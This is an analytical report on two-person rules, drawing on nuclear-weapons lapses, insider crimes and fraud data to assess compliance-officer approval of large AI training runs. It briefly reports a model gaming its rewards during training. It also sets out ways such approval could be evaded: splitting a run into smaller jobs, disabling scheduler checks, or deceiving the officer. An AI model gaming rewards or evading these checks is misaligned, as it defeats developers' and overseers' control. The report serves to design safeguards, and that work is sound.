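The 1977 change was part of Rivet Save, a program meant mainly to save money. The program cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's history of the launch equipment, *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. Shifts fell from 36 hours to 24, and launch centers no longer needed a second crew on site. The remaining crews had to return to duty more often, so the Air Force let one officer sleep during the shift.

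To make this safe, engineers took the enable code out of the launch center and installed a new panel. The crew now had to dial in an unlock code, which would arrive only as part of a launch order. A 1978 checklist has a step for entering the unlock code.

Before the change, an awake colleague was the main protection against an officer who wanted to misuse the equipment. One person could not turn both launch keys, but someone alone for hours might tamper with the controls or threaten a sleeping partner. Afterwards, the crew could not enable a missile without a code kept elsewhere, even if one officer was asleep or overpowered, or both had agreed to act together.

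The code, which is held elsewhere, protects only against an unauthorized launch. While one officer naps, the other can still damage equipment or let in an intruder. Blair objected that napping breaks the two-person rule and that saving money was a poor reason for an exception. He is right that napping weakens protection against damage and intrusion, but the code probably protects against an unauthorized launch better than a tired colleague would.

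Similarly, an AI developer's computers could be set up so that a large training run cannot start without a key held by an outside body. That would protect against an inattentive or corrupt officer. Blair's account of the missile codes suggests that an organization that wants to start runs quickly should not control the key. If he is right, the missile force had switches for a code from the early 1960s until 1977, but the organization that wanted fast launches left them set to all zeros, which every crew knew.

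### Six warheads flown from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its pilots did not know were aboard. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber carried six missiles under each wing, and those under one wing still had their warheads.

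The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon because some of its parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work. As a result, nobody removed the warheads from one of the pylons due to fly.

Four groups then had to check which payload the missiles carried. A fifth did so at Barksdale:

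| Group | Required check | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Verify every weapon inside before other work began | Did not do it properly |
| Crew towing the missiles | Verify the payloads before moving them | Skipped it |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Skipped it |
| Bomber crew | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked only one pylon |
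| Towing crew at Barksdale | Verify the payloads after unloading | Found the warheads |

The bomber crew checked the harmless pylon, according to *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A deputy maintenance chief at Minot noticed that a pylon was not the expected one but did not tell a supervisor, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

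At Minot, a second person was usually present, and many people handled the missiles, but they failed to check them. If each of the four groups had independently missed the warheads 10 percent of the time, all four would have missed them on one flight in 10,000. But the groups all believed the missiles were harmless and had picked up similar shortcuts, so their checks failed together.

The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews started hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Some crews did not think "verify" required a visual check. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside. Staff had once marked a pylon of missiles without warheads by putting signs on several sides and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they used only a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, although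 it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles.

The Air Force blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline "among a small group of airmen" at the two bases. It also found a long-term decline in discipline, which Senator John Warner said was hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The Defense Science Board's interviews support the broader explanation, because crews that had not handled these missiles were also confused about the rules. Inspectors had missed the problem, partly because their exercises sometimes involved only one aircraft.

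Because personnel believed the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, the bomber also stood at Minot overnight without the extra guards that a nuclear-armed aircraft requires. According to a U.S. Air Force timeline, it landed at Barksdale at 11:23 a.m., and the towing crew identified the warheads after 8:37 p.m. By then, the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours.

An Air Force general estimated at the hearing that about 25 people had failed in their duties. The Air Force temporarily decertified 90 people, then recertified those it found were not involved, so a count of decertifications can include many people who did nothing wrong. It removed seven leaders, including the commander of the bomb wing at Minot, and took action under military law against 13 people.

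The Barksdale crew had no more reason than the others to expect warheads, but it followed the procedure and found them. An AI compliance officer would also need to make checks without a reason to expect a problem. If only large training runs require approval, the officer must also check some of the jobs that the developer calls small.

### Open blast doors

The Air Force lets one of the two launch officers sleep only when the launch center's blast door is closed and no one else is inside. The rule keeps a single officer from having to deal with a visitor while also watching the equipment.

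Crews at two bases broke this rule in 2013. At Minot in April, an officer left the door open to receive food from the site's chef while a crewmate slept, as CNN's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013) reports. One officer lost $2,246 in pay for two months and received a reprimand. The other received a milder letter and admitted having done the same thing "a few" times before.

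The second case, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in May, came to light when a maintenance worker found the deputy commander asleep in the center with the door open and reported it. According to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, the deputy first denied it, then confessed and said that her commander had encouraged her to lie. The commander lost $3,045 in pay for two months and faced possible discharge, while the deputy received a reprimand.

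In both cases, one member of the pair was asleep and could not check the other. If the deputy's account is true, the Malmstrom officers then began covering up their lapse together. Once two people have broken a rule on the same shift, either one risks punishment by reporting the other. The maintenance worker had no such reason to stay silent. A compliance officer at an AI developer who carelessly approved one bad run could face the same problem, because reporting the engineers would expose the officer's own mistake.

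The Air Force said other safeguards had kept the missiles secure, which is plausible because an intruder would have had to pass several layers of protection before reaching the door. But Blair warned that someone who got inside might obtain secret codes, and that replacing the codes could disrupt the ability to launch.

These were the only disciplinary cases over blast doors in at least two years. The force had 450 missiles, ten to a launch center, so crews at its 45 centers would have worked about 33,000 day-long shifts in that time. The low rate of two cases in 33,000 shifts is a poor measure of how often crews left the door open, because one of the four officers had broken the rule several times without being caught, and officials told reporters that there had been other undetected violations.

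Burns (2013), in *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*, reported that the Air Force had taken launch authority away from 17 missile officers after a poor review of their unit. The Associated Press (2013) later put the number at 19 and said the officers had to retrain for weeks. Two officers who do not know the procedure cannot catch each other's mistakes, even if both are awake and honest.

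### Cheating, drugs and silence

Launch officers take monthly exams on their procedures. In 2014, investigators discovered that officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on the exams. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, a short account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives an initial figure of 34 officers and reports that the number decertified eventually reached 92.

Malmstrom's wing had about a third of the country's 450 missiles, so it needed roughly 30 officers on duty at a time. The 92 officers were enough to fill those positions three times. For many shifts, the Air Force had no sound evidence that either officer knew enough to notice a wrong act by the other.

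Cheating of this kind requires cooperation, so the officers involved were doing more than failing to watch each other. Neither screening nor the duty to report prevented it, and investigators came across it only while looking into drug use. If each of 92 people had independently had even a 5 percent chance of reporting the cheating, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than 1 percent. It seems more likely that they shared an understanding that nobody would tell.

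These officers would not necessarily have helped with an unauthorized launch. Someone may share exam answers because it seems harmless or because everyone else does it. But a covert training run might also seem harmless to a compliance officer, especially if the engineers describe it as routine research and colleagues have approved similar jobs.

The drug investigation involved 11 officers and concerned cocaine and ecstasy. Drug use had been the leading cause of decertification in the Cold War program, which covered guards as well as launch crews. Drugs may impair a user's judgment at work, and colleagues who take them together have a reason not to report each other.

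The supervisor who should receive a report may also be hiding the incident. Blair's 2008 letter describes a launch officer in Wyoming who accidentally fired a pistol while on duty in the late 1980s. Members of the officer's squadron, including its commander, tried to hide the incident and failed. The rules on reporting would have suggested that an airman report the shot to that same commander.

### Guards at Y-12

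Guards at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the Energy Department stores weapons-grade uranium, also cheated on security tests. Bunn and Sagan recount the department's 2004 finding that Wackenhut, the security contractor, had rigged mock attacks for years. Up to three weeks before an attack, managers told guards how many attackers to expect and which buildings they would target. Managers also replaced weaker guards with better prepared ones. Several participants said that guards had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so that it could not record them as shot.

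Wackenhut received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Its managers took part in the cheating, so adding another guard to each team would have made little difference. An outside body that tests compliance officers with staged invitations would likewise have to keep the developer's managers from learning about the tests in advance.

In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and set off several alarms. Nobody responded until the protesters had been hammering for some time on a building that contained enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the pre-dawn hammering but assumed it was construction work.

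Those guards were present and awake, but they had learned from experience to assume that alarms were false. A compliance officer who reviews hundreds of harmless training jobs for each suspicious one could easily come to assume that every job is harmless. Officers might decide more carefully if they were asked for approval only when it matters.

### Nearly 1,500 Dull Sword reports

Blair also cites a list of "Dull Sword" incidents, the Air Force's term for its less serious nuclear weapon safety problems. The list contains nearly 1,500 incidents from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. His figure comes from records released under the Freedom of Information Act.

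The total Blair gives includes mechanical failures in weapons and handling equipment, security lapses, and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. A broken hoist would count even if two people were present and attentive. Violations of the two-person rule would fall mainly among the safety violations and security lapses, but Blair gives no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell from the total how common they were.

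More reports can also be a good sign, because a unit that records every faulty part and every minute someone spends alone with a weapon will look worse on paper than one that hides its mistakes. For example, the cheating by officers at Malmstrom did not appear in the records until someone caught them.

### What a clean record can prove

Despite these lapses, no one is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. A former Air Force chief of staff called the possibility of a missile launch without the president's approval "as close to zero as anything I can imagine." Elise Rowan quotes him in *A Perfect Record*, a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), but doubts that the record can establish that the risk is so low.

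The United States has had no unauthorized launch or detonation since the two-person rule came into use around 1960, but that record can't rule out a risk of 1 percent a year, which would be alarming for an event this serious. If the yearly chance has been *p* throughout, the chance of 66 years without such an event is (1 − *p*)<sup>66</sup>. That is 3 percent if *p* is 5 percent, 52 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and 94 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent. A yearly risk of 5 percent is therefore hard to believe, and 0.1 percent fits the record best of the three.

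Analysts can also estimate the risk by combining the chances that individual safeguards fail. Rowan points out that these estimates depend on judgment and may overlook causes that make several safeguards fail at once. She describes an analyst who put the chance of an error in one step of a Navy procedure at one in a million, citing the operator's training but no evidence for the number. The people who handled the missiles at Minot were also trained, and they still made errors. The organizations that assess American nuclear weapons also build or deploy them, so they have an interest in finding the risk low.

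Even if the risk of an unauthorized launch is very low, the two-person rule may be only part of the reason. Codes, guards, screening and other launch centers also help prevent one. Rowan knows of no close call involving an unauthorized launch, which could mean that the safeguards deterred people or that almost nobody wanted to misuse a weapon. In several of the known lapses, the second person failed and no disaster followed. The record is therefore better evidence for having several different barriers than for relying on a second person.

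An unauthorized nuclear explosion would be impossible to miss, so the absence of known cases almost certainly means there have been none. A developer, however, could finish a covert training run without outsiders noticing. Years without a known violation would therefore be weak evidence that compliance officers were preventing violations, unless inspectors had another way to find the runs that officers missed.

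## Cases in which two insiders conspired or were coerced

In the known nuclear lapses, people broke rules for rest, convenience or a better exam score, and there is no evidence that any of them was trying to misuse a weapon. A developer that wants a compliance officer to help hide a training run, however, needs a deliberate accomplice. Records of theft, fraud and assassination by insiders show that people can find such accomplices. Those records are much less informative about how often people look for one and fail, which matters more for co-authorization.

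### Sixty-two insider crimes

Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that insiders will never conspire, and write that insider conspiracies made up "approximately 10 percent" of the crimes in one database. That database comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for the Energy Department that reports higher figures. Insiders conspiring only with each other committed 12 of the 62 crimes, or 19 percent. Insiders worked with outsiders in another 32, and 8 of those involved more than one insider. Two or more insiders therefore took part in 20 crimes, or 32 percent.

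Hoffman and colleagues say their sample is selective and can only describe the crimes in it, so these percentages don't estimate how common conspiracies are. They wanted crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear facility, and picked 97 from older RAND lists, press reports and other open sources. They dropped 22, mostly because the crimes were unsolved or too little information was available, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. Most of those victims were banks and armored-car companies, which seemed to fear bad publicity. Some of the remaining targets had no guards, and none had security like that of a nuclear facility.

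Most of the 12 insider conspiracies also provide little evidence about two-person rules, because the thieves did not need each other. Only two of the crimes required a particular person's help, and in most of the others, the insiders could have reached the goods without conspiring. Hoffman and colleagues think these insiders joined with others mainly for psychological reinforcement. Dishonest partners in the dice games encouraged each other in a similar way.

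A Nevada bank had a rule that no employee could open the vault alone but did not enforce it, so a supervisor was able to steal $2.7 million without an accomplice inside the bank. She pretended to lock up, then came back at night with two outsiders.

The nearest parallel to a corrupt co-authorization comes from a post office where eight employees stole $104,500. One of them was the head supervisor of the window clerks, who gave the second signature on the clerks' end-of-day tallies. He signed the tallies as correct when he knew that cash was missing.

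At a branch of the Federal Reserve, 11 of the 16 employees in the coin department stole more than $60,000 over two years. A routine audit eventually exposed them. If the bank had picked two of the 16 at random to watch the money, both would have been among the thieves 46 percent of the time. When so many people in a department are dishonest, a second person from outside the department is a much better safeguard than one from inside it.

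Ten of the 12 insider conspiracies lasted for an extended period, compared with 31 percent of the crimes that insiders committed with outsiders. Accomplices can evidently stay loyal for as long as a large training run takes. The sample may exaggerate how often they do, since auditors have more chances to find a conspiracy that lasts for years.

### What nuclear security experts believed

*Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (Bunn and Harrell, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of experts from 18 countries that had nuclear weapons or material that could be used to make them. The experts rated how credible various threats were in their own country, from 1 ("incredible") to 4 ("highly credible"). On average, they rated the threat from a single insider 3.1 and the threat from a small group of insiders 1.9.

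Of the 18 experts who answered this survey's question about a small group of insiders, six called the threat incredible, eight modestly credible, three somewhat credible and one, an American answering for the Energy Department, highly credible. Bunn and Sagan are right that most experts doubted the threat, though they miss the one exception when they write that no one rated multiple insiders as highly credible.

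The doubters' ratings are harder to interpret. Bunn and Harrell concluded from conversations with the experts that some were judging whether an attack could succeed against their sites' security, and others whether anyone might try one. An expert who trusts the two-person rule could call a conspiracy not credible for that reason alone, so the ratings are poor evidence that the rule works. Most of the experts also managed or regulated the security they were judging.

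Insiders conspired at a Russian nuclear weapons facility in 1998, and two of the Indian prime minister's guards killed her in 1984. Even so, none of the three Russian experts later rated the threat from a group of insiders above "modestly credible", and the Indian expert rated it "incredible".

### Collusion in workplace fraud

The largest recent collection, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) compiled it by surveying its members about people who defraud their own employers.

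| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of these frauds involved more than one person, but the partner was often someone outside the organization. Fellow employees made up 48 percent of the partners, vendors 29 percent and customers 11 percent. If those proportions hold case by case, a little under a quarter of all the frauds involved two or more employees.

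Even that figure is probably too high for fraud in general. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and frauds with several participants tend to be larger, so examiners were more likely to choose them.

The effect could be large. Suppose only 10 percent of frauds involve collusion, each examiner chooses from six cases, and a collusive fraud is always larger than a solo one. The examiner will then describe a collusive fraud whenever at least one of the six is collusive, which happens 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 47 percent, of the time. That is close to ACFE's 49 percent. In reality some solo frauds are larger than collusive ones, so the bias must be smaller than in this example.

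The survey also has a bias in the other direction. ACFE counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. If accomplices hide their frauds better than lone fraudsters do, the survey will miss more of them.

ACFE's figures on detection are more encouraging for co-authorization, because people do report their colleagues. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, long enough for a developer to finish a large training run.

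The victims referred only 54 percent of cases to law enforcement, and 35 percent of those that made no referral cited fear of bad publicity. An AI developer would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a compliance officer's report, even if its leaders had no part in the covert run.

### Attempts that leave no record

Suppose that in one industry 100 people would start a covert training run if they could do it alone. A new rule requires them to get a compliance officer's approval. Ninety give up because they are afraid to ask, five ask and are reported, and five find an officer who agrees. In another industry with the same rule, ten people would start a covert run. All ten ask, and five are reported while the other five succeed. Investigators who detected every case would find five conspiracies and five reported approaches in each industry, even though the rule stopped 95 percent of the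 would-be violators in the first and half in the second.

The difference comes entirely from the 90 people who gave up. They left investigators no evidence, and many may never have mentioned the idea to anyone.

The share of crimes that involve collusion is no better a measure. If every site enforced a two-person rule perfectly, every successful violation would involve a second person in some way. Collusion might then account for most of the remaining crimes even if the rule had prevented nearly all crime. A high share could therefore mean either that accomplices are easy to find or that acting alone has become impossible.

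In one case in the RAND database, a recruit backed out. A cargo agent at an international airline had planned a robbery with another employee, who withdrew and accepted $10,000 to keep quiet. The agent went ahead with other accomplices, who took $5 million in cash and nearly $1 million in jewels. In the recruitment model, the employee who withdrew would be a quiet refuser. We know about the refusal only because the robbery took place and somebody investigated it. If the agent had also given up, RAND would have had no crime to include.

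A better test, which none of these studies attempts, would compare similar workplaces with and without a two-person rule and count all violations at each, including those by people acting alone. The comparison would be misleading unless investigators were equally good at finding violations at both kinds of workplace.

### Willing partners

A second person who is awake and paying attention can still fail to stop a wrongful act because they are willing, coerced or deceived. A willing partner knows what is happening and chooses to help, and only this case is collusion. A coerced partner also knows but can't safely refuse, while a deceived partner believes that the act is legitimate.

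Screening is meant to exclude people who would willingly join a conspiracy, but a clean record is weak evidence that someone would refuse. In ACFE's survey, 88 percent of the perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge. The only insider conspiracy at a nuclear facility among RAND's cases involved two employees of a commercial power plant who had both served on nuclear-powered Navy vessels. They had passed thorough background checks and a psychological test, and a screener looking for debts or addiction would have had no reason to reject them. They vandalized fuel at the plant because they believed its safeguards were inadequate, then held a press conference about what they had done.

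The attempted theft in Russia in 1998 was much more dangerous. According to Bunn and Sagan, a group of insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. That was about 12 times the 1.5 kilograms that Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee, had stolen from another Russian facility six years earlier.

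The evidence for the 1998 attempt is thin. Russia's Federal Security Service announced it and took credit for stopping it, so the service had a reason to make the threat sound serious. An official in charge of nuclear accounting later gave a little more detail. Neither identified the material, and Bunn learned that it was highly enriched uranium from a 2000 interview with an atomic energy ministry official. Bunn and Sagan do not report how many people were involved, how they recruited each other or who gave them away. The attempt shows that insiders at a nuclear weapons site can find partners, but it does not show how hard that was or whether any rule forced them to look for partners.

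The assassination of Indira Gandhi shows how one cause can affect two guards at once. In June 1984, Gandhi, then prime minister of India, sent forces against Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats followed, and officials assigned extra guards to her residence. The officer in charge of her security later said that the security team had been trying to prevent an attack from outside and had not imagined one from within the house.

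Other officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed Sikhs from her own house. On October 31, two of her Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, killed her. Beant Singh had guarded her for years and was a favorite of hers, while Satwant Singh was new to the job.

Gandhi had a serious reason for refusing, and religion is a crude test of loyalty. But the two guards probably shared a grievance over the attack on the temple, so neither was an independent check on the other. An engineer and a compliance officer could similarly both come to believe that a covert training run was justified, for example because they feared a rival would otherwise get ahead. The officer's long experience and good relations with the company would not prevent that, just as Beant Singh's did not.

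The assassination is weaker evidence about how easily people can find an accomplice when they need one, because each guard was close enough to attack Gandhi alone and no procedure required the other's consent.

### A coerced partner

According to Bunn and Sagan, the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast would open only if two managers worked together, so robbers took both managers' families hostage.

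According to *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery*, a report by Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, three masked men came to the home of Chris Ward, who worked at the bank, on Sunday, December 19, 2004. They held his family there and drove him to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Two men dressed as police officers had already got into that house by pretending to bring news of a road accident, and had taken the McMullans captive.

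On Monday, the robbers sent both men to work with orders to behave normally. At 6 p.m., Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a bag and handed it to a man in the street. The police believed this was a rehearsal. A van collected crates of money at 7 p.m. and came back for more an hour later. Nobody raised the alarm until nearly midnight, by which time the robbers had £26.5 million.

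Because of the two-person rule, the robbers had to take two households hostage instead of one. Neither employee could then be expected to stop the other, because the robbers were threatening both families. Background checks do not help against this kind of coercion, since a threat to a family can work just as well on an honest employee.

Prosecutors later charged Ward with robbery and false imprisonment, calling him the "inside man". Their case was circumstantial. The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports that an essential part of it was how Ward came to be on the late shift that day. Differences over the staff roster emerged during the trial, and the prosecution decided to offer no more evidence. In October 2008, the judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts. Bunn and Sagan present the robbery as an insider conspiracy, but by their own account both employees acted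 under coercion, and no court found that either took part willingly.

Investigators have some reason to doubt people who say they were forced to help. In the RAND database, a bank teller in Los Angeles had two friends pretend to take him hostage, and an employee in Tennessee who had given robbers keys and uniforms was later found bound and gagged. But real victims can also come under suspicion. Ward had faced charges for almost three years when the trial collapsed. A compliance officer who approved a training run because of a threat might expect similar treatment and not report the threat.

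Violent coercion seems to be rare. Hoffman and colleagues found no coerced participants in the 12 insider conspiracies they studied, and judged that outsiders would be more likely to get an insider's help through bribery. Violence would also be harder to use for a training run than for a robbery. The Northern Bank robbers had to control two families for about a day, but a large run can last for months, and an officer who approved it under threat would have many chances to tell someone. A company's leaders would be more likely to threaten the officer's job, and they could keep up that threat indefinitely.

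Conspirators can also use threats to silence coworkers whose help they don't need. Twenty-two baggage handlers at an American airline smuggled about 300 pounds of cocaine a week into Miami and intimidated coworkers who knew about it into silence. Engineers who notice a covert training run could face similar pressure, so protecting only the compliance officer would leave many possible witnesses exposed.

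### A deceived partner

An insider who deceives the second person avoids the risk of asking for help. A US government task force's definition of insider threats, quoted by the Nautilus Institute, covers people who cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an honest employee who was tricked.

One bank manager in the RAND database embezzled $1.1 million in six months by transferring money to accounts under false names. To hide the transfers, he told tellers he needed to borrow their computer terminals and identification numbers, and they did not question his authority. The bank's records would then have linked the transfers to several people, though he alone was responsible. In Chicago, an armored-car guard persuaded the two employees on duty with him to leave the premises, then let in six accomplices who helped him take $4.3 million.

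The RAND researchers classified the bank manager as a lone insider, which is reasonable because the tellers did not conspire with him. With this classification, however, figures on collusion leave out some of the ways a second person can fail. An engineer who got approval for a covert training run by describing it as routine research would also count as acting alone.

Deception also defeats the main deterrent in co-authorization, because an officer who thinks a request is ordinary has no reason to report it. Paying officers well, protecting them from dismissal and screening them for honesty would not help them recognize a false description of a request.

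A state lottery adopted better safeguards after insiders rigged a drawing. A television announcer, a stagehand, a set designer and a lottery official had tampered with some of the numbered balls, and the announcer's friends had bought large quantities of tickets, winning $1.2 million. The lottery now has officials, an accountant and a group of senior citizens watch every drawing, and it weighs the balls before and after they are chosen. The witnesses make it harder to recruit everyone in the room, and weighing the balls can reveal tampering even if a clever trick fools all of them. For a training run, the equivalent would be to measure how much computation a job uses and compare it with what the engineers told the compliance officer.

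## Two-person approval in computer operations and at AI developers

A training run starts with a command to a computer. Software can block the command until a second person approves it, so the rule doesn't have to depend on a colleague stepping in. But the administrators who maintain that software can usually change it, so one of them may be able to get around the rule alone.

### The NSA after Snowden

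Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Administrators keep computers running, so they can reach files that ordinary users can't. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The Independent's *NSA to tighten security in wake of Edward Snowden leaks* reports that Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, then announced a "two-man rule", under which administrators would need a colleague present whenever they accessed sensitive intelligence.

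Auditors later examined a narrower version of the rule, which applied to rooms. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general checked seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had adopted after the leak, including two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. The National Security Archive has published the audit with heavy redactions. Staff at the four sites visited authorized entry consistently, but at three of them auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. Either of two people in a room could therefore reach an open machine while the other was looking elsewhere.

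A rule that controls access to rooms also doesn't restrict an administrator who logs in from outside them. To address this, the NSA was relying on stronger login checks for administrators and software to monitor their activity. The auditors found that the login checks were only partly in place and the monitoring was not effectively implemented.

The NSA had also set out to reduce the number of people with privileged access. It didn't know how many there were before the leak, and officials no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. They took access away from some users, made them reapply, and reported the result as a reduction. The number then rose steadily. In June 2015, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures, but the auditors found that some of those were only partly done.

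The NSA replied that it had moved fast in an emergency and significantly reduced its risks, which may well be true. Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among the steps the agency had implemented. But the NSA's inspector general reported in 2018 that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

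The audits checked whether the rule was in place, so they can't show whether it would have stopped another leak like Snowden's. They show that an agency with an urgent reason to adopt a two-person rule had not done so properly after five years, and had overstated its progress. An outside body that requires approval for training runs should therefore test the requirement by submitting an unapproved job and checking whether the computers run it.

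### Splitting a key

One way to stop an administrator from acting alone is to divide the secret that unlocks a system among several people. The military uses the term "two-person integrity" for preventing anyone from having sole access to cryptographic keys. Cutting a key in half is crude, because each holder then knows half the key and losing either half makes the key unusable. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which lets an organization choose how many holders are needed to recover the key and reveals nothing about it to a smaller group.

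Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic works like a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2. The person splitting the secret picks a random number, say 3, and gives person *x* the value 7 + 3*x*. The first person gets 10, the second gets 2 and the third gets 5.

If the first two people meet, they subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which is 3 on this clock. This is the random number, and subtracting it from the first person's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first person alone knows only that the secret plus some random number makes 10, so every secret from 0 to 10 is still equally possible. Real systems use enormous numbers. To require three holders, they use a curve instead of the straight line.

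ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, uses this kind of threshold to protect the master key that authenticates the top of the naming system. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices. Activating a device requires smart cards controlled by at least three of seven volunteers from outside ICANN, so ICANN's staff can't use the key without them.

A developer and an outside body could each hold a share of the key that authorizes large training runs. They should combine their shares only inside a secure device, since anyone who saw the reassembled key could use it alone the next time. A split key protects only the authorization, so two honest holders can still approve a run whose description is false.

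### How a large training run starts

Companies organize the work differently, but a large run generally has four stages.

| Stage | Who usually takes part | Where software could require approval |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and computing time | Executives, research leads, managers of the computer cluster | The limit on how many chips a team can use |
| Code and data | Researchers, engineers, data specialists, reviewers | The step that adds code to the shared codebase or releases a dataset |
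| Job submission | An engineer or an automated tool | The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips |
| Monitoring and restarts | Engineers on call, researchers who follow the results | A permit that expires unless someone renews it |

The budget stage is too early for a reliable check. A team can get thousands of chips for one project and use them for another, and the code may not exist yet. By the monitoring stage, training has already begun.

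The best point for the main approval is job submission, because the request specifies the code version, data, settings and number of chips. Software can turn the request into a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. If the compliance officer signs the fingerprint and the scheduler accepts only a matching job, an engineer can't get approval for one job and then run another, though the officer still has to work out what the approved code does.

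Whoever administers the scheduler could switch off the check or run jobs on machines the scheduler doesn't control. So changes to the scheduler would need the same approval as a large run, and someone would have to compare the jobs the scheduler records with the work the chips actually do.

Approval also has to continue after the launch, because engineers regularly save the model's weights and restart from the latest copy when hardware fails or training goes wrong. Suppose a run lasts 60 days and stops five times a day. An officer who had to approve every restart would do so 300 times, and would probably stop reading the requests within the first week. A seven-day permit could instead cover any restart that uses the same code and data, so the officer would issue only nine permits during the run.

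Saved weights also make a threshold easy to get around, because a large run can be split into ten jobs that each use a tenth of the computation and start from the weights the previous job saved. To prevent this, the scheduler has to add up all the computation that went into a set of weights, including earlier jobs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run that changed after it started. In February 2026, the company, which develops the Claude models, was training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Staff saw signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks, so they discarded three days of training, changed the practice tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. An approval tied to the original tasks would no longer have matched the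 run.

In April, the company froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems and required every repaired task to pass a new certification before entering another run. So at least one developer already requires approval for some of what goes into a training run. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in training.

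### What Anthropic requires two people to approve

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. The company wanted this for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and noted that major technology companies already used it widely.

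Two years later, Anthropic described a more specific control in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorization when making the request. The permission expires automatically. Some code changes also need extra reviewers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that a second employee must approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources". It did not name those resources, and it removed part of the accompanying note for public safety reasons.

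Neither description lists starting a training run among the actions that need two people. Anthropic may have such a rule and keep it private, but these documents contain no evidence of one. They are also weak evidence about other developers, whose controls may differ.

The rule on weights would not fill the gap. A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers, so its developer doesn't need access to existing weights. Further training of an existing model does require them, but a job may read them through an automated account without an employee requesting access. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it did not say that it had eliminated such accounts.

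Code review comes closer to covering a launch, because a run needs code. According to the February report, people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, including the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models. But the review covers only some research code, and could miss an experiment whose code never enters the shared codebase. A Claude model also checks whether proposed changes do what their stated purpose says. A compliance officer could use the same kind of tool to check whether a job matches an engineer's description of it.

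These controls are meant mainly to keep outsiders and low-level insiders from stealing weights. Anthropic's standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition probably includes many of the engineers who could carry out a covert training run.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter controls for AI developers once AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Restrictions or monitoring would keep any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around a company's internal rules on using its models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. It also covers only the use of models, so it would not necessarily stop a chief executive from ordering the training of a new one.

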